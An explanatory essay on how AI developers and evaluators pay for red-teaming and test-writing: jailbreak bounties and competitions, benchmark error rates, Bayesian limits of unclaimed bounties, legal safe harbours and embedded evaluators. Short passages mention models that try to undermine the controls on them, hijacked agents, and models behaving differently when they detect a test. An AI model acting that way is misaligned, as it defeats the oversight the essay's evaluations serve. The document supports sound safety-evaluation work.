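| Anthropic's bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to $25,000 | Vetted | – | 4 universal jailbreaks |
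| OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty | $25,000, or $10,000 with several prompts | Vetted | – | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty | $25,000, later $50,000 | Vetted | – | – |

None of these organisers varied the reward at random, so the table can't show how much skill an extra $10,000 attracts. Anthropic's maximum rose from $15,000 to $25,000 and then $35,000, but the safeguards also changed each time. Google, by contrast, raised its bounty within one continuing programme, which can be compared with other programmes.

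The rewards are hard to compare by size. The agent challenge had a prize pool of $171,800, but its most successful entrant won $9,262, less than the $25,000 bounty. Someone confident of finding a universal jailbreak could expect more from the bounty, while a beginner would be better off in the competition. The strongest attackers may never have entered.

Still, the records show that some amateurs can break leading AI models and that attracting people who can doesn't always take large sums. Hundreds of people broke models for an average of about $1,000 each or less. It remains uncertain how much money would attract the few who can find the most serious failures.

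### What repeat winners gained

Gray Swan's website advertises to entrants with the words "Break AI. Win Prizes. Get Discovered." By October 2025, Gray Swan had more than 6,600 members and had paid out over $350,000, or about $53 per member. Its most successful competitor, Wyatt Walls, had won $10,870 across all its competitions, which a consultant charging $150 an hour would earn in less than two working weeks.

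Eight of the ten leaders in the agent challenge were also among the site's 15 highest earners. This overlap is weak evidence of lasting skill, because most of them won the bulk of their money in the agent challenge. Clovis Mint, for example, had won $9,262 there and only about $220 elsewhere. Walls is a better example of repeated success, with nearly $5,000 from other competitions.

These sums seem too small to be the main attraction for anyone with well-paid alternatives, though they could matter a lot to a student or someone in a lower-wage country. Gray Swan also runs weekly challenges with no prize money, which suggests it expects some people to take part for practice or enjoyment.

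A job could be worth far more than the prizes. The top ten in the agent challenge won fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. If an interview adds five percentage points to someone's chance of getting a job that pays $60,000 a year more than they earn now, it is worth $3,000 on average in the first year alone. First place paid $2,000. The interview is worth almost nothing to an expert who already has a good job in the field. Career rewards are therefore likely to attract talented people early in their careers, but few established experts.

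Status is harder to separate from career benefits, because a public ranking can provide both. Most of the leaders competed under nicknames such as zardav and P1njec70r. A high rank under a nickname can earn respect among other red-teamers, but it will impress an employer only if the competitor reveals their identity.

Valen Tagliabue is the clearest case of someone succeeding in quite different programmes. Tagliabue, who had a background in psychology and biology, won the first HackAPrompt and was then the first person to pass all eight levels of Anthropic's public test. Yanni puts Tagliabue's winnings from the Anthropic competition at $23,000. The advertised prize was $10,000, so the higher figure may include other payments. Winning twice against different opponents is much better evidence of skill than winning once. But it doesn't show why Tagliabue entered, since people could enter the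 same competitions because they enjoy breaking AI models, want to be known for it or hope to make a living from it.

Gray Swan's interviews could turn winners into professionals, though its results don't record who was hired. If the interviews do lead to jobs, the competition works as a month-long recruitment test for the best entrants. Those hired would join the kind of specialist team that sponsors use alongside their bounties, and some would no longer have the time or permission to compete. A competition that is good at finding talent may therefore keep losing its strongest entrants, and its public entrants will stay highly skilled only if newcomers improve quickly enough to replace them.

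## Prizes for writing tests of AI systems

Someone who breaks a model's safeguards can prove it with a copy of the conversation, but the writer of a test question has to supply the right answer, and the organiser needs another person who can check it. Bad entries waste reviewers' time, just as machine-written bug reports and the invalid translations on Taskcn did. A bad question can also end up in the finished test, where it counts against models that answer correctly. If the test is meant to detect dangerous abilities, the organiser may then underestimate what a model can do.

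Paying for questions that models get wrong can raise the share of faulty questions in a test. Suppose people write 1,000 questions and, by honest mistake, attach a wrong answer to 50 of them. The organiser keeps only the questions that a leading model fails. If the model can solve 90% of the 950 sound questions, 95 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain too, because the model's answer is unlikely to match the writer's mistake. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to about a third.

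### Humanity's Last Exam

In autumn 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI offered $500,000 for questions that would be hard even for experts. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Contributors first tested their questions on leading models, making over 70,000 attempts. Human reviewers then assessed the questions that the models got wrong, about 13,000 in all. The first public version contained 3,000 of these, according to Scale AI, and the organisers later cut it to 2,500, about one in five of the questions reviewed.

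The prize pool averages about $38 per question reviewed and $200 per question in the final test. A specialist who charges $150 an hour wouldn't spend an afternoon on a question for that amount. At most 550 questions could win money, so co-authorship was the only reward for at least 1,950 of the final 2,500.

Reviewers didn't have to fully verify an answer if doing so would take more than about five minutes. Five minutes on each of the 13,000 questions still adds up to almost 1,100 hours. An hour on each, at $150 an hour, would have cost nearly $2 million, about four times the prize pool. Spending an hour on each of the final 2,500 questions alone would have cost $375,000.

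Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the given answers to 15.4% of the questions, and to about 18% of those in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. They also cited an audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole test using experts and repeated attempts by AI models. They confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as originally released, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up almost three-quarters of the test, but they were not necessarily all wrong. An uncertain question may be sound but outside the auditors' expertise, and some repairs seem to have changed only the worked explanation.

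The effect on models' scores gives a better idea of the damage. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If their scores on the other questions stayed about the same, roughly a quarter of the questions had an error of this kind. A model that knew everything would then have scored only about 75% on the original test. (Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes AI models itself, but the correction raised the scores of its competitors too.)

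### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Checking is much easier when the questions are simple, as they were in an earlier contest, the 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize, which asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that it offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. Entrants had to write at least 300 examples, test them on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and explain why the task mattered. One winning task redefined familiar symbols, for example by telling the model that π meant 462, and then asked questions that depended on the new meaning.

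The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds. They awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, but decided that no entry deserved a second prize or the grand prize. They paid out $55,000 of the $250,000 on offer.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that an entry with wrong labels could easily have won. If someone swaps the labels on a set of simple true-or-false questions, better models will get lower scores. The organisers therefore hired people to answer at least 50 examples from each winning task, and their answers matched 98% to 100% of the labels. The organisers also ran the tasks on private models that entrants couldn't have tuned their examples to.

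However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the 11 winning tasks, performance improved again once models were large enough. This makes it harder to blame the entrants for the unawarded prizes. More skilled entrants might have found stronger examples, but there may have been few to find.

### Paying by the hour

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, wanted longer tasks, such as finding security flaws in a network. Its *Bounty* asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some over 20. The tasks also had to be free of bugs and loopholes, so that success or failure would reflect the agent's ability.

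METR paid task writers at least $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, so a ten-hour task earned about $3,000. Especially good tasks could earn up to 50% more. Because the payment didn't depend on how long the writer took, someone who built and tested a ten-hour task in 20 hours would make $150 an hour, while someone who took 60 hours would make $50. These terms suit people who already know the work and can turn it into a test quickly.

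They also give writers a reason to pad their tasks. METR made its own estimate of the time required, and could pay less for repeated steps or steps without evidence that they worked.

By November 2024, METR had paid out over $100,000, enough for about 330 hours of tasks at the basic rate. In *Pausing the Bounty*, METR then closed the programme to new submissions indefinitely and invited people to do contract work instead. The announcement gave no reason, but a contract lets METR choose the writer before the work starts, so neither side is left with a finished task that METR can't use.

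In late 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute invited people to design tests of whether AI agents could do risky things without supervision, such as copying themselves across the internet. Its technical staff reviewed the designs, and only people whose designs passed went on to build their tests. They received £2,000 for computing costs, feedback as they worked and, where possible, an early indication of their chances of being paid.

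AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 for each hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. That is comparable to the $150 an hour the expert in the earlier example could earn from clients. The expert would still risk working unpaid, but could find out whether AISI liked the idea before giving up much paid work. AISI extended the deadline for designs by two weeks because of "higher-than-expected interest". This suggests that the terms attracted people, but it doesn't show how skilled they were.

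### Rewarding tests that already existed

The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition, which opened in March 2024, paid for complete benchmarks (sets of tasks with a method of scoring them). It received nearly 100 submissions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Eight of them shared $250,000, with three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000.

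Researchers could enter a paper they had already written if they had published it after the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement. AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents, won a first prize in April 2025. Invariant Labs, which developed it with the university ETH Zurich, said the team had released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

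Another first prize went to Cybench, a test of hacking skills. A team of students working under Stanford professors created it, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Anthropic and the American and British government institutes had used Cybench to evaluate models before the prizes were announced.

Students and professors have to publish papers anyway, so both teams might well have done the same work without a prize. SafeBench may have steered some research groups towards safety during the 11 months it was open, but the two winners are better evidence that the judges could recognise good tests than that $50,000 caused anyone to write one. The organisers did get work that other experts had already examined or used, which made them less likely to reward something useless.

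### Commissioning questions from mathematicians

An organiser can also approach experts directly. For FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the research group Epoch AI worked with over 60 mathematicians, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem. OpenAI funded the work and commissioned 300 of the questions. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20.

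In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The error rate was therefore 42%, about eight times the original estimate. A low estimated error rate can mean that the problems haven't been checked carefully enough.

Paying more didn't solve the problem either. The hardest 50 problems, called Tier 4, came from a small group of mathematicians, who received $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. If all 50 earned this amount, they cost $375,000, or about 37 times as much per question as Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI later corrected 12 of them and removed seven, a total of 38%, which is only slightly below the 43% for the easier problems.

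Because the mathematicians were paid only if the model failed, they could earn $7,500 from a mistake in the answer as easily as from a hard problem. Faulty grading has the same effect. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reported a fault in the automatic grader for one problem, which five versions of OpenAI's models had solved without getting credit.

| Programme | Reward per accepted item | Share accepted | Result of later checks |
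|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | $200 a question on average | 19% of those reviewed | Experts disagreed with 15% to 18% of answers |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $5,000 a task | 11% | People agreed with 98% to 100% of labels |
| METR | About $3,000 for a ten-hour task | – | – |
| AISI | £3,000 to £15,000 a task | – | – |
| SafeBench | $20,000 or $50,000 a benchmark | About 8% | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Up to $7,500 a problem | – | Errors in 38% of problems |

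Some of the checks behind these error rates were much more thorough than others, so we can't tell from them whether prizes or commissions produce better questions. The rates do suggest that the difficulty of checking a question affects its quality more than the price paid for it. Almost anyone can check whether a model has repeated a sentence correctly, but few people can check a research-level problem in number theory, and they may need days. An organiser with a fixed budget might get a better test by spending less on writers and more on reviewers.

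### Who wrote the questions

Humanity's Last Exam had nearly 1,000 contributors, whom Phan and colleagues describe as mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. But the paper ranks contributors by number of accepted questions, and many near the top are listed as "independent". They could be specialists between jobs, retired academics or talented amateurs.

Tung Nguyen, second on the list, teaches at Texas A&M University. In an interview with Texas A&M (2026), Nguyen called the exam "a method for understanding where these systems are strong and where they struggle". That may well have been a reason to take part, but the interview doesn't rule out the prize money as another, since few academics would mention that motive to their university's press office.

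Co-authorship probably mattered most to students and people without a university post. A professor with many publications gains little from being one of 1,000 authors. One accepted question was enough to earn authorship, so people who wrote many more must have wanted something else, such as more chances at the prize money or a higher place in the author list.

METR offered public credit and a faster route through its hiring process, which would appeal to people who wanted to work in the field. The Tier 4 mathematicians needed these rewards less. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes how 30 of the world's most renowned mathematicians met in Berkeley for a weekend in spring 2025 to try to beat the model.

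As well as raising the reward, the organisers made it easier to take part. Epoch AI covered the mathematicians' travel and asked each of them to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research. Someone who has spent years on a technique can write a problem about it much faster than an outsider. If it took 20 hours, $7,500 would come to $375 an hour, and the weekend also offered the company of other mathematicians.

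### Questions without a known answer

Some newer tests don't ask the writer for an answer. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, people propose problems that nobody has solved. According to 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, proposers are then offered a paid contract to write a precise statement of the problem and a computer program that checks solutions. This requires them to know what would count as a solution. The pay depends mainly on how complex the program is.

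Another of the group's benchmarks, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 open problems and uses the proof-checking program Lean to verify solutions. Epoch AI warns that this requires AI systems to write their proofs in Lean's formal language as well as solve the problems. Someone also has to translate each problem into that language, and Lean will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated problem.

The First Proof project uses human graders instead. In June 2026, it published the results of a test in which mathematicians graded AI systems' answers to research-level questions. Nature described the test as the first of its kind. Graders can recognise a correct answer that the question's writer didn't expect, but the organisers need the graders' time again for every new model.

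## What an unclaimed bounty shows and how to set the reward

An unclaimed bounty is evidence that a system is safe only to the extent that the people who tried would have found a flaw if there had been one. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a sponsor can conclude:

chance of a flaw after silence = (prior × M) / (prior × M + 1 − prior)

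The prior is the chance of a flaw before the bounty opened, and M is the chance that every entrant misses a flaw that exists. If no entrant could have found a flaw, M is 1 and the result equals the prior.

Suppose a sponsor thinks there is an 80% chance that its model has a serious flaw. The bounty attracts 200 novices, who each have a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and perhaps some experts, who each have a 20% chance. Nobody claims the reward.

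| Entrants | Chance that all of them miss a flaw | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 novices | 82% | 77% |
| 200 novices and 5 experts | 27% | 52% |
| 200 novices and 10 experts | 9% | 26% |

A single expert has an 80% chance of missing the flaw, and the 200 novices together have a slightly higher chance of missing it. Their failure to find a flaw is therefore slightly weaker evidence that none exists than one expert's failure would be, so the number of entrants is a poor guide to what an unclaimed bounty shows.

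The example also assumes that anyone who finds the flaw reports it. If each expert who found it had a 50% chance of reporting it, silence from ten experts would lower the chance of a flaw to 53% instead of 26%.

### When experts use the same methods

Multiplying the experts' chances of failure together assumes that one expert's failure doesn't make another's more likely. But experts in the same field read the same papers and try many of the same attacks. Ozment (2004) suggests in *Bug Auctions* that shared methods may lead testers to the same flaws first. In a later dissertation, Ozment examined statistical models that assume people discover flaws independently, and found that this is not always true.

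In the extreme case, all ten experts use identical methods, so either they all find the flaw or none of them does. If none does, that is no stronger evidence than one expert finding nothing, and the chance of a flaw falls only to 72%.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose the experts' usual methods can reach half of the flaws a model might have, and each expert has a 40% chance of finding a flaw in that half and no chance of finding one in the other. Each expert's overall chance is still 20%, but silence from five experts now lowers the chance of a flaw to 64%, and silence from ten lowers it to 62%. Adding more experts of the same kind would not bring it below 62%, because they would all miss the same flaws.

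Something like this may have happened with the version of Anthropic's safeguards that survived a bounty before outside specialists broke it with help from automated tools. A sponsor that can afford ten experts should therefore look for people with different backgrounds, even if some have slightly weaker records.

### The price of a flaw as a measure of security

A market in flaws might let a sponsor measure security without estimating anyone's skill. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw. A company would offer a fixed reward for each new flaw and repair every flaw reported until the reports stopped. If nobody would supply a flaw for $10,000, the company could say that its product cost at least $10,000 to break.

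The company could also offer to buy a flaw in a competitor's product. If someone sold it one for $5,000, the competitor's cost to break would be at most that. Schechter gives the example of the encryption company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys. He suggests that this may have helped the industry to adopt its system. A paper quoted in Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) credits Schechter's thesis with another name for the cost to break, the "market price of vulnerability".

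A sale is much stronger evidence than an unclaimed bounty. A $5,000 sale proves that somebody was willing to sell a flaw for $5,000. We can conclude something from an unclaimed $10,000 bounty only if we assume, as Schechter does, that anyone who could find a flaw for less than $10,000 would do so.

But people have to decide whether to search before they know if they will succeed. Suppose an expert gives up $6,000 of paid work for a 40-hour attempt and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw if it exists. Finding an existing flaw would take five attempts on average and cost about $30,000. If the expert thinks there is only an 80% chance that the flaw exists, each attempt has a 16% chance of success, and the reward must be at least $37,500 to make it worthwhile. A $35,000 bounty could therefore go unclaimed even if the flaw exists and would cost only about $30,000 to find.

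The price is also a poor guide to how safe a system is from attackers who stand to gain far more than the bounty. By Schechter's own reasoning, a system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief only if the thief can't use the same attack ten times or more. Attackers can often reuse a software flaw against every customer. In the winter of 2005–06, according to Financial Cryptography, hackers sold an exploit for a Windows flaw to anyone who would pay $4,000, and it caused widespread trouble for Microsoft and its users.

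Ozment accepts that the information a popular product protects is almost certainly worth more than any reward its maker would offer. But he argues that criminals often struggle to turn access into money, and that the measure is mainly useful for comparing products. The point about money doesn't help with safeguards against biological weapons, because people who want a weapon aren't trying to make money. An unclaimed $50,000 bounty can show that nobody would sell a jailbreak for that price, but people who want a weapon might pay or do much more to get one.

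Some people who find a flaw will exploit it or sell it elsewhere for more. Even someone who reports it to the company could also sell it before the company fixes it. Ozment suggests holding back part of the reward if anyone exploits the flaw before it is fixed.

A reward could also go unclaimed because finders fear legal action from the company. *Economics of Vulnerabilities* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) argues that legal threats and uncertainty would probably distort a market in flaws so much that its prices would be hard to use.

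### What a programme should publish

For outsiders to learn anything from a bounty's silence, the sponsor has to publish enough for them to estimate M. That means at least:

- entrants' track records from before the programme, such as how many had already broken a similar system
- how many hours they spent, and how those hours were spread across entrants
- how much an entrant could expect to earn per hour, given a realistic chance of success
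- what access they had, including any limits on requests and any risk of losing their accounts
- which versions they tested, and whether the safeguards changed during the programme

The total number of hours doesn't show how many people took part or how long each one spent. Anthropic's figure of 1,700 hours for one version of its safeguards could mean about 40 people spending 40 hours each or 1,700 people spending one hour each. The expected hourly pay helps to show who stayed away. If it was $20, the money probably didn't attract most consultants.

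OpenAI specified the version in its GPT-5.5 bounty, which covered the model only in Codex Desktop and required the jailbreak to work from a clean chat. An unclaimed reward would therefore be little evidence about the same model in another product. The programme's secrecy rules also kept entrants from saying publicly how close they had come, but a sponsor can publish all five items on the list without revealing a working jailbreak.

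Counting the people who tried is harder in an open programme, because most of those who fail never report anything. Ozment proposes that an independent organisation register testers in advance and charge them a lower fee for each report. People who come across a flaw by chance could still report it without registering. He would keep the exact number of testers secret, because a small group who knew they had no rivals could agree to withhold reports until the reward rose. A sponsor could avoid this problem by publishing the number only after the programme closes.

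### How large the prize must be

Under the entry condition, the smallest prize that will attract a given number of experts who care only about money is the cost of an attempt divided by each expert's chance of winning. Each attempt costs $6,000, as before, and each expert has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that exists. The prior is 80%, and only the first finder gets paid. For simplicity, there are no novices and the experts' chances are independent.

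| Experts wanted | Each one's chance of winning | Prize needed | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | $37,500 | 76% |
| 3 | 13% | $46,000 | 67% |
| 5 | 11% | $56,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 7% | $84,000 | 30% |

On these numbers, a $25,000 bounty attracts no experts who are motivated by money, while a $50,000 bounty attracts three. The real figures for OpenAI's programme could be quite different, because some experts find the work interesting and others may need fewer hours. But the table shows how a sponsor can start with the confidence it wants and calculate the prize it needs.

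The number of experts rises faster with the prize in a bounty than in the contests described earlier. Somebody always wins those contests, but an expert who succeeds at a bounty will often be the only one who has.

The prize may also need to rise over time. Once five experts have tried and failed, the chance of a flaw has fallen to 57%, so a sixth expert who knows this would need about $53,000 to try, even with no rivals left. Schechter also recommended a rising reward, like the bug auction described earlier, though mainly to save money. In Ozment's illustration, a reward that starts at $250 reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a report. (He gives the increase as $1 a day, but his sums only work at $1 an hour.)

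Ozment would start with a high reward, however, because testers have to learn how a product works before they can find anything. After that, further searches take less effort. He also wants the sponsor to commit to a minimum duration or total payout, with an independent organisation holding the money, so that testers know their preparation won't be wasted.

### Spending $100,000

Besides offering a larger top prize, a sponsor can recruit skilled people by paying for partial results, screening entrants, paying them a flat fee or hiring evaluators on a salary. To compare these options, suppose the sponsor has $100,000, which must also cover the time its staff spend on applications and reports.

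Staff time costs $150 an hour. An open bounty attracts the 200 novices, who send in two reports each, while every expert sends in three. Checking a report takes half an hour, so the novices' 400 reports cost $30,000 to check. Screening keeps the novices out, but staff must spend an hour reading each of 100 applications, which costs $15,000. The experts are the same as before. Assume that half of them achieve a partial result, whether or not the model has the serious flaw.

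| How the money is offered | Experts who try | Chance of a flaw after silence | Spent if nobody finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty with a $69,000 prize | 6 | 46% | $31,000 |
| Screened bounty with an $83,000 prize | 9 | 35% | $17,000 |
| Screened bounty with a $68,000 prize and $3,000 for a partial result | 10 | 30% | $32,000 |
| Screened entry with a $3,000 fee and a $50,000 prize | 11 | 26% | $50,000 |
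| Screened entry with a $6,000 fee and no prize | 13 | 18% | $96,000 |
| One evaluator hired for 16 weeks | 1, for 16 times as long | 10% at best | $96,000 |

The flat fee seems to buy the most skill, but only if the experts work just as hard without a prize. If they put in less effort and each one's chance of finding a flaw falls from 20% to 10%, the chance that a flaw exists drops only to 50% when all thirteen report nothing. Screening could also fail. If only seven of the thirteen are experts and the other six have no chance of finding a flaw, the chance that one exists drops only to 46%, the same as with the open bounty.

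The hired evaluator's 10% is even more optimistic because it treats each week as a fresh attempt, when somebody who has failed for ten weeks is probably running out of ideas. But an employee can build tools and learn the system in ways that 40 hours doesn't allow.

Bounties look better if the sponsor can reuse money that nobody claims. A silent screened bounty costs only $17,000, so the sponsor could offer almost the same prize to another group. Paying for partial results costs more but shows how close people came, which a single top prize can't. (The sponsor would go over budget if more than half of the experts achieved a partial result and somebody also won the top prize.)

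A modest fee plus a prize seems the safest choice. The fee halves what each expert risks, and the prize gives them a reason to keep working. The sponsor could choose experts by their track records, as Metaculus does when it hires Pro Forecasters.

The cost of checking reports could easily exceed the open bounty's budget. If AI tools led the novices to send in 4,000 reports instead of 400, checking them would cost $300,000, three times the budget. An open programme with this problem would need an automatic grader or a deposit that spammers lose.

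### Legal protection for testers

Legal risk adds to the cost of entering, and a sponsor can reduce that risk without raising the prize. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 1% chance of a legal dispute that would cost $50,000. This adds $500 to the expected cost of an attempt, and the prize needed to attract ten such experts rises from $84,000 to $91,000. A promise not to sue would cost the sponsor much less than the extra $7,000.

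Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI companies make two commitments to people who test their models in good faith. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and give up copyright claims that they had bypassed technical protections.

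Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend accounts for good-faith research, would offer an appeal and would restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended over public-interest research. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work lost several accounts without warning. Researchers told them that uncertainty about the consequences could push people towards less important problems, such as testing harmless prompts instead of dangerous ones. An unclaimed bounty could then be badly misleading, because testers would avoid the failures that matter most. The evidence comes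 from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such research, so it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered ordinary security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, which made their promises not to sue much less reassuring. OpenAI extended its protection to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer offering comprehensive protection.

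In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it builds on a 2022 policy under which the US Justice Department stopped seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. A company can't itself promise protection from prosecution, so testers whose work might involve illegal content still need the government to clarify its position.

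A safe harbour matters most for people who attack a company's model without an invitation, because invited testers already have permission. Uninvited testers may also be the most likely to find something the company didn't think to ask about.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Since autumn 2026, some AI companies have gone further and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started getting access much like an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its findings, although Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information.

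In November, OpenAI announced similar pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

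Six people working full-time for 16 weeks would put in 3,840 hours, which would cost $576,000 at $150 an hour, almost six times the budget in the example. The sums may become much larger. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Finding a failure takes access as well as skill. Bounties usually test a finished model, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Even a very large prize would not let an outsider find a failure that appeared only during training.

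Even so, when evaluators inside a company report nothing, the reason can be as unclear as when nobody claims a bounty. Six excellent researchers may find nothing because they couldn't see the relevant records, or they may find something they aren't allowed to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that access in OpenAI's pilot was much more restricted than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

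Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four organisations but agrees that the access falls short of the promise. He quotes Apollo's account of its terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

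That last right is particularly valuable because it lets readers judge what a lack of findings means. Bounty entrants could have a similar right to describe the limits on their work without revealing any jailbreaks. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the terms depend largely on what each organisation can negotiate.

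### What open bounties can still find

Hired experts may all miss the same flaws, and an open bounty is one way to reach people who would look elsewhere. In the earlier example, ten experts could find only half of the possible flaws, and after they found nothing, the chance of a flaw was still 62%. Suppose an outsider then tries a different method, which has a 20% chance of finding a flaw of the kind the experts can't find. If the outsider also finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 57%. Going from five experts to ten had lowered it by only two percentage points.

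Ordinary software gives some reason to expect this. Ozment notes that companies often receive many new bug reports after releasing a complex product, because customers use it in ways that the testers couldn't anticipate or reproduce.

Longpre and colleagues list many weaknesses that outside researchers found in AI models after release, including some in languages with relatively little training data. A company's safety staff may be too few or too similar to think of everything its users will try. Participants in open competitions have also successfully attacked models from companies that employ their own red-teamers. In one competition that CAISI helped analyse, some families of attacks worked across different models and tasks.

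Open entry also limits a sponsor's power to choose its critics. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers believed knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes, and that some applicants to company programmes never received an answer. They suggest letting universities or other independent organisations decide who gets access. An open bounty doesn't require anyone to choose who takes part, provided its rules protect people who find something embarrassing.

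A sponsor with $100,000 could therefore spend most of it on screened experts and keep a smaller open bounty running with an automatic grader. Anyone who did well in the open bounty could join the next screened group and would already have a record on the same kind of task.
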